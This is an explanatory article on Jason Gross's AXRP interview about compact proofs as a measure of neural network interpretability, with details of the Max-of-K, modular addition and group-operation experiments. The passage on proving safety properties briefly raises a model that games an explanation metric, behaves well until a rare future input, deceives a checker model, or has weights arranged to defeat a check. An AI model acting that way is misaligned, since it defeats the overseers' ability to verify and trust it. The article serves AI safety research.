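# Jason Gross on AXRP episode 40: compact proofs and interpretability

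## What a compact proof is and why Gross wants one

Jason Gross works on software verification, which means proving mathematically that programs do what they should, and on understanding how neural networks compute. During his doctorate he was on the team that verified encryption code for HTTPS, the protocol behind secure web pages. He also helps develop Coq (now called Rocq), a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a formal proof. Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, interviewed him in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, published on 28 March 2025. Most of the conversation is about a proposal to grade an explanation of a neural network by turning it into a proof about the network's performance, then checking how long the proof is and how much it establishes.

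A neural network turns inputs into outputs using many stored numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights gradually, and no programmer writes down the resulting algorithm. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out that algorithm by studying the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes as it processes an input. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) counts induction heads among the field's best-supported findings. These are components of language models that continue repeated patterns, so that if B followed A earlier in a text, the model predicts B the next time A appears.

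Such explanations can look convincing and still be wrong. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two research teams that analysed the same algorithmic task and gave seemingly valid explanations of the same model, but with contradictory mechanisms. Readers have no good reason to choose between them without an agreed test, and Gross's proofs could serve as one.

### The theorem and its proof

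The theorem always has the same form, which Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Take one trained network M, with its weights fixed. Take a probability distribution D over inputs t and their correct labels l, and a scoring function f that compares a label with the network's output. The theorem is then

s̄ = E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b, with (l, t) drawn from D.

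In words, the network's expected score s̄ is at least the bound b. If f gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected score is the accuracy. Gross and his co-authors used that score and made all inputs equally likely.

The proof combines a program, C, with an argument, Q. C takes a network's weights and returns a number, and Q is an argument that this number never exceeds the true expected score, whatever weights C receives. Running C on the weights of M yields b, and the whole proof consists of Q and a record of that run. The team wrote C in PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks, and worked out Q on paper, though Gross told Filan that a proof assistant could handle both.

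Because Q covers all possible weights, a mistaken theory of the network cannot lead to a false theorem. The team's test case, Max-of-K, is the task of finding the largest of several numbers. Suppose a researcher thinks that a network does this by paying attention to the largest number and copying it, and designs C around that idea. If the network does something else, the theorem is still true, but C returns a low number and the researcher learns that the theory was poor.

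For his October 2024 Topos Institute talk, *Compact Proofs*, Gross wrote the simplest possible C in a few lines of code. It runs the network on every possible input, counts the correct answers and divides by the number of inputs. Q is then trivial. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. A compact proof gives a useful bound with far less.

### Length, tightness and the baseline

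Gross and colleagues judge a proof by its tightness and its length. Tightness is b/s̄, the bound divided by the true score. A bound close to the true score is tight, and one near zero is vacuous, meaning true but useless. Length is a proxy for the work of checking the proof. The weights alone are much longer than any reasonable Q, so the researchers leave Q out and measure only the record of running C. They give this length both as a formula for how it grows with the size of the network and the input, and as an estimated number of arithmetic operations.

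In some proof systems, including the family Coq belongs to, the checker can run computations, so a very short proof can require a very long calculation. For these systems, the team counts the steps needed to check the proof rather than the symbols in it.

The time it takes to find a proof does not count toward its length. Gross compared it to the months a researcher spends studying a network, which nobody includes in the length of the resulting explanation. For example, some of the team's proofs use a singular value decomposition, which breaks a table of numbers into simple components, and the team counts only the work of confirming that the components are valid and multiply back to the original table. This makes sense for a measure of understanding, since a good explanation may be hard to discover but easy to follow. However, a short proof may have taken an impractically long time to find,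 which matters to anyone who wants to use proofs in practice.

Gross's baseline is the accuracy bound one can prove without understanding the network. Without running the network at all, one can prove that its accuracy is at least 0%. Running it on half of the inputs proves an accuracy of at least 50% if it gets all of those right. The computation used to search for a proof isn't counted, so the proof can use inputs already known to give correct answers. The bound then rises linearly with the computation used in the proof until it reaches the true accuracy. Gross hypothesizes that understanding the network lets a proof beat this baseline, with a better bound for the same computation or the same bound for less.

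There is a lot of room to improve on brute force because it scales badly. With a vocabulary of 64 symbols, each extra symbol of input multiplies the number of cases by 64. A shorter proof has to treat many inputs as one case, which is only safe if the network handles them alike. This requires interpretability, because someone has to know which differences between inputs the network ignores.

### From guarantees to a measure of understanding

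One of the two reasons Gross gave Filan for wanting proofs is that they cover rare inputs. Testing a model on a random sample reveals little about an unusual kind of input on which it fails badly, but a proof has to account for every input in the distribution.

Filan raised the concern that the theorem is about an average, and someone who fears a rare catastrophe does not care much about averages. Gross answered that the proofs sort inputs into cases, bound the worst result in each case, and only then combine the cases by their probability. One can easily change that last step without altering the strategy, either by giving a dangerous class of inputs a heavy weight or by asking for a proof that at most n inputs fail, or that none does. Gross and colleagues add that D can be much broader than the training data and can include whatever an adversary might send.

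The logic is sound, but Gross warned that the bounds might get much worse. Even a good bound on average accuracy can be useless for this purpose. A proof that a model answers correctly on at least 95% of inputs is compatible with errors on up to 5% of them, and the failures Filan had in mind are far rarer than that.

Gross's other reason for wanting compact proofs is automation. If a powerful AI system is to explain networks, it needs a target that it cannot game by producing something that scores well and explains nothing. His example was OpenAI's early work in which one GPT model wrote labels for the neurons of another. He liked the work but found it hard to say how far anyone should trust the labels. A proof, by contrast, can be checked, and if it is valid, its length and tightness show how deep the understanding goes.

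Plausible but unhelpful explanations are still a worry. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents predict how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. This method also grades explanations, and unlike compact proofs, it already works on real language models. But it tests predictions about particular edits, so it gives no assurance about inputs nobody tried.

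Gross began by hoping that compact proofs would provide guarantees. By the time of the interview, he mainly presented them as a measure of understanding, and he openly said this was because proofs about networks are very hard to get. Using proofs as a measure had already produced a finding that researchers could act on without a finished proof about GPT-4. The parts of a network that most resisted compression were the non-linearities, the steps where the output is not just a weighted sum of the inputs, so interpretability researchers should spend more effort on them.

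He also thinks the two aims are more closely related than they look. He said that finding a proof of reasonable length is in some sense "understanding-complete", meaning that it can't be done without understanding the network. Gross and colleagues argue that wherever someone gets stuck on a proof, their understanding of the network is incomplete too. They do not offer a general way to scale interpretability up to large models.

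*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a later paper that Gross co-wrote, applies this attitude. It starts from the position that better understanding of a model should give a shorter proof that the model does well on its training data. The paper sketches such a proof for a small language model, finds that the bound for the full model is vacuous, and uses the error terms to measure what the explanation misses.

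Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared compact proofs with three other approaches to interpretability and judged compact proofs promising because they directly reward accuracy and simplicity. Jaburi has co-written work on compact proofs with Gross, so this assessment is not fully independent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also note that nobody knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

### Why causal scrubbing is not enough

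Filan asked why Gross did not simply use an existing, demanding test for explanations. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes this test, which randomises everything that should not matter if an explanation is right and checks whether the behaviour persists.

Suppose a network receives three numbers, and the proposed explanation is that part A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, part B does the same for the second, a later part reports whether either check succeeded, and the third number plays no role. On the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), part A should carry the same information, since 5 and 8 both exceed 3. So the tester takes A's activation from the second input and inserts it while the network processes the first. The tester may also replace the third number with any other number. The tester makes as many such replacements as the explanation permits, throughout the network.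 If performance drops, something in the explanation is wrong.

This measures faithfulness, or how well an explanation matches what the network does. Gross complains that it does not measure how much has been explained. For example, the explanation "the whole network matters" permits no replacements, so performance cannot drop and the score is perfect.

Penalising explanations for the number of parts they mention works only if they must divide up the computation exactly as the network does. Otherwise, somebody can propose a single part that runs the entire network. Filan suggested compressing the description of each part, as with a zip file, and counting the bits. Gross replied with the example of a network that finds the maximum of its inputs perfectly. "It computes max" is a very short and entirely accurate description of that network, but it doesn't explain how the network finds the maximum,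 and Filan agreed that this was a problem.

Compact proofs handle both cases. If the explanation is the whole network, the proof is the full-length brute-force proof, so it gets no credit for compactness. If the explanation is "it computes max", the proof still has to show that this is true for these particular weights. A program C that didn't use the weights could only return zero, because its answer must hold for every network, including those that always get the maximum wrong.

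Gross wants to compress the record of the network's computation over all inputs, not the network itself. A smaller program or network does not always do less computation. A loop, for example, takes little code but may run for millions of steps. A network rebuilt with a much wider middle layer, in which only a few units are active at a time, would take more space to write down but need less work for each input.

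*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) instead grades explanations by description length, the space needed to write them down. The paper acknowledges that standard measures of this kind assume unlimited computing capacity and so are a poor model of human readers. This is close to Gross's objection, since someone with unlimited capacity could unroll any loop without effort.

Causal scrubbing is still a useful test, and Redwood Research never presented it as a complete one. Redwood's researchers say that it cannot rule out every incorrect hypothesis, and they expect users to start with broad explanations and make them more specific. A careful researcher can work that way, but an automated system optimizing for a high score would gain nothing by going beyond the broad explanation. Filan defended the method by pointing out that it had shown published explanations to hold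 up less well than people had thought. Gross called it "pretty great" and said that a probabilistic version of compact proofs would look much like causal scrubbing, with the amount of computation added to the score.

The remaining difference is how the two methods treat whatever the explanation leaves out. Causal scrubbing fills it in with random samples, while a compact proof uses the values that would hurt performance most, an approach Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. This makes the bound certain but much harder to keep above zero.

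### Does it matter which property one proves?

Filan told Gross that he saw two big difficulties with proofs about very large models: writing them, and knowing what to prove. "This network names the largest number" is easy to state precisely, but nobody has a formula for "this model is safe". Gross thought knowing what to prove was much the smaller difficulty.

1. Some statement is always available, even if it is only a weak stand-in for safety. One could prove that on any sequence up to a given length, a second model, asked whether the first model's output is dangerous, answers no. The second model need not be especially trustworthy.
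2. A short enough proof of that statement has no room for incidental detail, so it has to run through the main mechanisms that produce the behaviour.
3. The mechanisms that matter for the stand-in will, with luck, be the ones that matter for real safety.
4. People can learn those mechanisms from the proof, and can then judge whether the outputs look harmless because they are harmless or for some worse reason.

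The proof guarantees only the weak statement. Any confidence about safety comes from reading the proof, which is why Gross holds that the choice of theorem matters less as the proof gets shorter.

The third step is the weakest. Gross presented it as a hope, based on the general observation that compressed explanations tend to generalise. The fourth is also uncertain. Filan worried that he might read a machine-made proof and understand no more than before. Gross conceded that this could happen, but said a compact proof would at least show that an explanation exists, leaving only the problem of translating it from mathematics into terms a person can understand.

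Gross used an analogy from ordinary software to show how proving a very mild property can rule out a whole class of attacks. Suppose someone proves that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. That proof would rule out remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine, because an attacker with that power could print a document.

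The example is good, but it depends on two conditions that are hard to carry over to a language model. First, the dangerous behaviour has to make the mild violation possible, as running arbitrary code makes printing possible. A model that deceives the second model in step 1 need not violate anything. Second, the property has to hold without exception. Gross noted that proving unwanted printing is "very rare" would not give the property one wants, and a bound on average performance is normally a statement of that kind.

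Filan did not see how a good bound on training data could reassure him about a model that behaves well until some hard-to-find future input, or about one whose answers look good without being good. For the first case, Gross proposed enlarging the distribution to all sequences up to some length, but Filan observed that this makes the proof even harder. For the second, Gross argued that knowing why an answer looks good gives people more ways to detect a gap between looking good and being good, and that the gap is only worrying if a lot of optimisation went into making the answer look good.

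But Filan replied that a very capable model does a lot of optimisation, since it solves problems that people cannot, and that any accurate explanation of the model would have to include this. Gross said that, if so, a compact proof would also provide a general understanding of how optimisers work, well beyond anything available today.

Filan then saw how much the argument assumed. A compact proof about such a model would be so powerful that the other problems would hardly matter by comparison, and this made him far more pessimistic about ever getting one. Gross agreed that pessimism was warranted.

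## What the Max-of-K experiments showed

Gross and colleagues tested the idea on deliberately simple transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Each reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. It has one layer with one attention head, a component that lets the network draw information from other positions in its input. It lacks a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the block of neurons that normally follows attention. The team chose four numbers because the brute-force proof wasn't feasible for longer inputs.

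The team trained 151 networks from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible ones. The networks' average accuracy over all possible sequences was 0.9992. The team then ran 102 proof strategies on every network: the brute-force proof, one proof of intermediate length, and 100 variants of a shorter proof.

Gross told Filan that he found these proofs by first limiting how much computation they could take. He might decide, for example, that the computation should grow no faster than the cube of the vocabulary size, the number of different symbols the network can read (64 here). This limited how many cases he could distinguish, so he looked for the division into cases that captured as much of the network's behaviour as possible.

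### How the networks find the largest number

Each input number is a token, the unit in which a transformer reads its input. At the last position, the network computes a score for each of the 64 possible answers and chooses the highest. Gross and colleagues split this computation into three paths. The QK circuit determines how much the last position attends to each token. The OV circuit determines what each token adds to the scores. The direct path bypasses the attention head and adds the last token's own contribution to the scores.

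In the QK circuit, larger tokens get higher attention scores, and the score rises by an average of 1.236 each time the token increases by one. The softmax function turns these scores into weights by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so each increase of one multiplies a token's weight by about 3.4. In the sequence 17, 40, 3, 25, this gives 40 about 100 million times the weight of 25. The largest token gets a smaller share of the attention when the other tokens are close to it in size. If the input is 40 and three copies of 39, the 40 gets only slightly more than half.

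The order of the tokens hardly matters. When the team set the position-dependent part of the attention scores to zero, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

The OV circuit copies tokens larger than about 6, meaning that each raises its own score more than any other token's. Copying is unreliable for smaller tokens, but this only matters when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of sequences. Gross attributes the unreliability to the networks having seen very few such sequences in training. The direct path contributes little, so the networks essentially attend to the largest token and copy it.

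### Three proofs, from longest to shortest

The table gives the estimated number of arithmetic operations and the average bound for Gross and colleagues' main proofs. The second column shows how the number of operations grows with the vocabulary size v when the input has four numbers.

| Proof | Growth in cost | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v⁵ | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | v³ | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
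| Sub-cubic | v² | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, without the "mean+diff" trick | v² | 2²¹ | 0.349 |

The cubic proof takes about one four-millionth of the computation that brute force does, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. On these estimates, brute force could check only about four sequences with the same computation. Gross told Filan that moving from brute force to the cubic proof takes surprisingly little understanding of the network. It requires knowing only that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single token, and everything else can be treated as error.

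The sequence 17, 40, 3, 25 shows how the saving works. Its largest token is 40 and its last is 25. The cubic proof never examines this sequence directly. It examines what the team calls pure sequences, which contain at most three distinct tokens: the largest, the last and one other. Keeping 40 and 25 in place and filling the two remaining positions with a repeated token gives two pure sequences:

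- 17, 40, 17, 25
- 3, 40, 3, 25

If the network names 40 on both of these, it must also name 40 on the original. To see why, pick any wrong answer. Let w₁₇ be the weight of token 17 before softmax divides by the total, and let v₁₇ be how strongly copying 17 favours the wrong answer over 40. Define w₃ and v₃ in the same way. The attention head's overall push towards the wrong answer is a weighted average over the four tokens. Write A for what the fixed tokens 40 and 25 add to the top of the fraction, and B for what they add to the bottom. Leaving position aside, the three sequences give

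- original: (A + w₁₇v₁₇ + w₃v₃) / (B + w₁₇ + w₃)
- with 17 repeated: (A + 2w₁₇v₁₇) / (B + 2w₁₇)
- with 3 repeated: (A + 2w₃v₃) / (B + 2w₃)

Adding the numerators of the last two fractions gives twice the numerator of the first, and the same holds for the denominators. So the first fraction is a weighted average of the other two and lies between them. The direct path adds the same amount in all three cases because it depends only on the last token. So if the wrong answer loses to 40 on both pure sequences, it also loses on the original. Gross and colleagues call this property the convexity of softmax and prove a version that allows for position.

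The same checks cover many sequences at once. For example, 3 × 40² = 4,800 sequences end in 25 and contain 40 exactly once, as their largest token, because the 40 can be in any of three positions and each of the other two tokens can be anything from 0 to 39. The proof needs only 40 checks for these sequences, one for each token that could fill both free positions. If n of the 40 pass, the network is certain to be right on at least 3n² sequences. Doing this for every combination of largest and last token takes about 180,000 checks instead of 16.8 million. Each check also takes little compute, because the proof multiplies out the network's matrices once and reuses the results.

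The bound is lower than the true accuracy because the proof assumes the least favourable order of tokens in every check. If a token fails its check, the proof also counts every sequence in that group containing the token as wrong, including those the network gets right.

A proof that runs in less than cubic time can't check every combination of largest, last and third token. It has to consider two at a time and assume the worst about the rest, which requires using more of the explanation of how the model works. Attention rises with token size whatever the last token is, so the proof can group together all tokens well below the largest. It then assumes that this group draws as much attention as the member that draws the most, and harms the output as much as the member that harms it most, even if these are different tokens.

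Such assumptions can easily ruin the bound, but the "mean+diff" trick recovers some of the loss. Suppose one quantity equals y and another is within 1 of −y, where y lies between 0 and 10. Their sum is never below −1. But minimising each separately gives 0 and −11, for a total of −11, because each minimum uses a different value of y. The trick adds the second quantity's average, −y, to the first quantity and subtracts it from the second before minimising. The minimums are then 0 and −1, which add up to the correct answer of −1. The trick works when a quantity depends strongly on one variable and weakly on another, and someone has to understand the network to know where that is true. In the sub-cubic proof, it raises the bound from 0.349 to 0.702.

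### How understanding relates to length and tightness

Gross and colleagues conclude that shorter proofs use more understanding. They measure this by counting unexplained dimensions, the numbers one would still need to measure to describe the network's behaviour completely if the proof's assumptions about its structure are right. A brute-force proof makes no such assumptions, so it leaves 64 scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ dimensions. The cubic proof treats the three paths as separate tables, which leaves about 2¹⁴. A proof that also simplifies the attention table leaves about 2¹².

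"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" calls this correlation suggestive, which seems right. It is partly built into the definition, because a proof has to enumerate whatever it does not explain, and enumeration takes computation. Most of the effect also comes from the huge gap between the brute-force proof and the others. Among the short proofs, the one with 2¹² unexplained dimensions takes slightly more computation than the basic sub-cubic proof, which has 2¹³.

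The places where the team got stuck are more persuasive evidence. They could not find a computationally efficient way to bound the OV circuit without multiplying out its matrices, and they did not understand how those matrices combine to produce copying. Conversely, one proof's bound weakened only slightly when they replaced the direct path's contribution for each last token with an average, which showed that the direct path hardly depends on the last token.

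The other conclusion is that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. Some of the short proofs replace the attention table with its largest component, which represents the rule that bigger tokens get more attention. This component is on average about 620 times as large as the next, but the ratio varies between networks, and the simplification is more accurate when the ratio is higher. Networks with higher ratios tended to get tighter bounds from the same type of proof.

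For the strategy with the clearest trend, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness (R² = 0.41). In networks with longer inputs or a larger vocabulary, R² ranged from 0.22 to 0.42. The relationship is moderate, but this test is fairer than the one for length because it compares the same proof across different networks.

Across all strategies, the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more understanding have worse bounds. In slides for NeurIPS 2024, a machine learning conference, Gross and colleagues present this as a puzzle. According to the paper, it happens because using an explanation to shorten a proof discards some detail that matters. Even a good explanation loses some of this detail, though less than a poor one of the same length.

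Gross and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a toy task, that they could not significantly compress the OV circuit, and that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insight. The last limitation matters because the method is meant to measure and encourage understanding. The team had worked out the algorithm with standard interpretability tools before they wrote the proofs. They also assume exact real-number arithmetic and leave rounding errors to future work.

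### Longer inputs and the comparison with GPT-4

Gross told Filan that the brute-force proof takes about a minute for four numbers but would take roughly as long as training GPT-4 for 20. This greatly understates the computation needed. The Max-of-20 networks that Gross and colleagues studied have a vocabulary of 64, which allows 2¹²⁰ sequences of 20 numbers. They estimated that brute force would need about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3. Even if training GPT-4 took a million times as much computation as training GPT-3, brute force would take about 2⁵⁰ times more than GPT-4. The comparison fits Max-of-10 much better, since brute force would need about 2⁸⁶ operations, roughly 250 times as many as training GPT-3.

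The correction strengthens Gross's point. The cubic proof runs in under two minutes at all of these lengths. It proves an average accuracy of 94.1% for five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for 20. The team reused the strategy without finding a new explanation for each length. However, the networks all perform the same task, so the result is only weak evidence of how hard it is to find a compact proof for another task.

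### Modular addition and group operations

Gross also co-wrote two papers that apply the method to harder tasks. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, studied the component that the Max-of-K networks lack, the MLP. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, which means that sums wrap around to 0 after 58, like hours on a clock. Each MLP had 512 neurons that apply ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles, but had not explained how the MLP processes them. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron computes the area of a rectangle under a curve, so that together the neurons approximate an integral. For inputs a and b, a possible answer c and a frequency k, it is

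∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π.

The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. With this explanation, the team could bound the MLP's error using an amount of computation close to the number of parameters plus the number of data points, whereas brute force requires the product of the two. But the bounds are loose. In the network they examined most closely, they proved that the relative error is at most 0.48 to 0.70, depending on the frequency, while the true error is 0.03 to 0.05. A bound below 1 is still informative, though it applies to the MLP's output and not the network's accuracy. Gross told Filan that the looseness reflects a gap in understanding. Rectangles that overestimate the area in one place offset underestimates elsewhere, and the team does not know how the network does this.

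In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to compare rival explanations. They trained 100 networks to take two rearrangements of five objects and output the result of doing one after the other. The 120 possible rearrangements form a mathematical group. Two earlier teams had proposed different explanations of such networks, and Wu and colleagues proposed one that combines elements of both. Their proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The average bound was only 50.4%, because the bound was near 100% for roughly half of the networks and 0% for the others. A proof based on one of the earlier explanations gave a bound of 0% for every network.

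When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor bounds, they found that many did depart from the proposed explanation. Among the 55% of networks without such departures, the average bound was 91.7%. But they warn against reading too much into a poor bound, because the earlier explanation contains correct observations and their way of turning it into a proof may have been more pessimistic than necessary. So although a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, a vacuous one may only mean that nobody has found the right proof.

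### What carried over between the tasks

Gross's view that non-linearities are the hardest part of a network to compress comes mainly from the modular addition work. Yip and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chain of matrices. A chain of any length can be multiplied out into a single matrix, so the description only needs that one matrix. ReLUs between the matrices prevent this, so the description has to include every matrix.

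Both follow-up papers got past this obstacle by using symmetry. Filan objected that this was to be expected, since group theory is the study of symmetry, and that language does not look very symmetric. Gross replied that he means something broader than rotations and reflections. In his sense, there is a symmetry whenever the network handles inputs the same way because the differences between them don't matter. In modular addition, for example, an integral around a full circle does not depend on where it starts, so one argument covers every possible answer. In language, he expects a network to treat synonyms, or two capitalisations of the same word, alike, which would let a proof handle them as one case.

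This broad notion is plausible, because a network that treated every input as a special case could not generalise to new ones. But it's much weaker than the symmetry in the two papers, where the researchers used exact mathematical structure in the task to determine which cases to merge. Synonyms are only roughly interchangeable, and a proof has to account for every difference between them.

The methods for bounding errors carried over more clearly. They worked in both later papers, although Gross had thought they might be specific to Max-of-K, and he expects them to apply to almost any network that relies on matrix multiplication. He told Filan that essentially all of the proof in these examples deals with error terms. In the group paper, checking the idealised network takes extremely little compute, while bounding its distance from the real one takes as much as running the network several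 times.

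## Why noise blocks the proofs, and whether heuristic arguments could help

Error terms take up most of a compact proof because trained networks contain many small numbers that appear to do nothing. Gross and colleagues call these structureless noise, or structureless errors. They rarely affect the network's answers, but proving this takes a lot of computation.

In the Max-of-K networks, for example, the attention scores form a 64-by-64 table that gives each token's score for each possible last token. The table's dominant pattern is that bigger tokens get more attention. Its singular value, which measures its size, averages about 7,800, compared with about 13 for the next pattern. Gross told Filan he thought the network does slightly better if one keeps only the dominant pattern.

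A proof can't delete the rest, because the theorem is about the network as it is, so it has to show that the rest never matters much. The simplest way is to multiply the four smaller matrices (grids of numbers) whose product is the whole table, subtract the main pattern, and look at what is left. But Gross wants proofs that take about as much computation as reading each weight once, and multiplying the matrices takes more. He therefore needs to show that the rest is small by examining the four matrices separately.

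### How small errors compound

Compact proofs rely on pessimal ablation, which sets whatever the explanation leaves out to the most harmful values. If the network still gives the right answer, it must also give the right answer with the real values. But when several unexplained parts feed into one another, the proof has to assume that their errors combine in the most damaging way, unless it shows how those errors are related.

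An invented example shows how quickly the gap between the worst case and the typical case grows. Suppose we multiply four matrices with an inner width of 32, where every entry is randomly +1 or −1. Each entry of the product is a sum of 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 terms, each +1 or −1. Most of the terms cancel, so the sum typically has a size of about √32,768 ≈ 181. But someone who knows only the sizes of the matrices' entries, and not their signs, can't rule out that all the terms have the same sign. The worst case is therefore 32,768, which is 181 times the typical size. With ten such matrices, the worst case would be almost six million times the typical size.

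Gross and colleagues ran into the same problem in a real network. They removed the largest patterns from each of the four matrices and asked how much the remaining noise could raise one token's score relative to another's. The true answer is 1.85. Increasing a token by one raises its score by about 7, so the noise is too weak to reverse the order of even two neighbouring tokens. The table shows what they could prove with different methods.

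| Method | Largest difference the noise could make |
|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices (exact) | 1.85 |
| Multiply out some of them and assume the worst about the rest | 5.67 |
| Multiply together the largest singular value of each matrix | 43 |
| Go through each matrix once, adding up worst cases | 97 |
| Multiply together the Frobenius norm of each matrix | 2,732 |

The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, is a quick-to-compute measure of the matrix's overall size. For the same network, it gives a bound of about 17 when applied to the product of the four matrices and 2,732 when applied to them separately. The scores of the smallest and largest tokens differ by only about 440, so the larger bound can't rule out that noise overwhelms the attention rule.

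The bound of 5.67 is good enough to use. Replacing it with the bound of 97, which takes less compute to calculate, lowers the average accuracy the proof guarantees from about 60% to 28%.

Gross and colleagues say they don't understand how the matrices combine without the errors compounding. They speculate that there is often no short, human-readable reason. This is a problem for using proof length to measure understanding, because if the errors cancel only by coincidence, a proof may be long even when the researcher hasn't missed a mechanism. Gross asked in his seminar slides, *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, whether anyone even wants an explanation of the noise.

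Gross gave an analogy with biology. A complete explanation of how a person grows would have to describe the growth processes and also show that nothing in the body acts like any of the poisons that could kill the person, some of which are lethal in tiny doses. Interpretability researchers spend little time on harmful behaviour that doesn't occur. Gross conceded that this may be fine if they only want to know how a network can do something at all, but it isn't enough to establish that a particular network actually works that way.

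### Why not just multiply the matrices?

Filan pointed out that multiplying matrices takes little compute compared with running a network on every input. Gross agreed. Even with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the attention table would have 2.5 billion entries, which is large but manageable.

The difficulty comes from non-linearities between the matrices, such as ReLUs. If one knew which ReLUs were active, one could merge the matrices on either side. But different inputs activate different ReLUs, so a proof would have to cover all the combinations that can occur. Gross agreed with Filan that this is basically equivalent to running the network on every input. Max-of-K networks have no ReLUs, so their noise is an easy version of the problem, where one can fall back on multiplying everything out.

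### Changing the network to get rid of the noise

One of Gross's remedies is to train the network a little more to shrink the noise. At the time of the interview, he was advising projects that tried to suppress it enough for proofs to work. This approach can only remove noise that serves no purpose.

Some noise is a side effect of useful computation elsewhere. For example, two parts of a network may store their results as different directions in the same activations. If the directions overlap slightly, each result adds noise to the other. Deleting one result would remove this noise, but it would also break whatever depends on that result.

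Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly orthogonal (they barely overlap), so the leaks are usually small. But proving this for a particular collection requires comparing every pair. Gross proposes replacing the random directions with systematically chosen ones whose overlap is known in advance, a technique called derandomisation.

A standard mathematical construction illustrates the idea, though Gross did not mention it. In 1,024 dimensions, take the 1,024 coordinate axes and the 1,024 directions given by the rows of a Hadamard matrix, a grid of +1s and −1s whose rows are orthogonal. No two of these 2,048 directions overlap by more than 1/32, where 1 means identical. A short general argument proves this, so nobody needs to check the roughly two million pairs. It is much harder to determine whether one can rearrange a trained network in this way without damaging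 it.

Gross said that checking random directions much faster than pair by pair would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science, but he did not name the problems.

Gross told Filan that he had not yet found a fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up. But both of his remedies change the network, so the proof would apply only to the altered version.

### Sampling the noise

Filan suggested leaving the network unchanged and giving up certainty. If the product of the matrices has N entries, one could compute about √N of them, chosen at random. If those are all small, the rest probably are too. He wondered whether computing a single entry would require multiplying the middle matrices in full, but one can instead multiply a single row of the first matrix by each of the others in turn.

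Gross liked the idea and said he had been looking for someone to work on it with him. He had started with proofs because he understood them better and because mathematicians have long agreed on what counts as a proof and how to combine proofs. Combining probabilistic checks requires knowing whether they are independent.

That is difficult here because different paths through a network share matrices. In a Max-of-K network, for example, the matrix that represents the input tokens is used in the attention scores, the copying and the direct path. Gross asked whether to reuse the same samples for each path or draw new ones, and how to combine the results into a statement about the network's output. He thought even the most naive approach might work, but had not gone through the details.

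The Max-of-K attention table has 4,096 entries, so Filan's rule would mean checking 64 of them. If all 64 were small, one could be 95% confident that no more than about 190 entries in the whole table were large. That guarantee may be good enough for a bound on average accuracy, but it offers little protection against a rare failure, since a single large entry could affect every input that contains a particular pair of tokens.

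Filan also warned against treating the weights as random, because someone, or the training process, might have arranged them to defeat the check. Choosing the entries to inspect at random instead makes the 95% confidence level hold for any weights, though the check can still easily miss a few bad entries.

### What ARC means by a heuristic argument

Gross and colleagues suggest that another way to relax the proofs is to replace worst-case reasoning with heuristic arguments. These come from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment. ARC funded the compact proofs project, and ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, advised it.

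Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced heuristic arguments in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). The presumption is that two quantities are unrelated until someone shows a connection. Suppose two conditions each hold on 1% of inputs. Without further information, the heuristic estimate is that both hold on 1% × 1%, or one input in 10,000. If someone then shows that the second always holds when the first does, the estimate rises to 1%. Unlike a valid proof, which stays valid whatever anyone learns later, a heuristic estimate can change with each new argument.

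In the invented example of four random matrices, this means presuming that the signs are unrelated. The estimated size of an entry is then about 181 instead of 32,768, and the noise is no longer a problem unless someone finds a reason for the signs to line up.

Gross said one could see heuristic arguments as proofs about the structured parts of a network, combined with sampling or a default assumption of randomness for the parts nobody manages to prove anything about. He stressed that this was his own view and "not at all the take of ARC theory".

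ARC wants to avoid relying on samples (*Competing with sampling*, 2025). Suppose a simple heuristic argument puts a network's average output at 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. ARC wants its estimator to answer 100/2ⁿ, where n is the number of bits in an input, which is practically 0 when n is large. This answer includes the 100 known outputs but doesn't extrapolate from them, because the estimator has no structural reason to do so. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, and the estimator should answer 1 only once it has that explanation.

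ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the network's structure in this way, though ARC hasn't formally defined the term. The explanation may be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people, because only an algorithm has to use it. Gross, by contrast, hopes people can learn from a compact proof.
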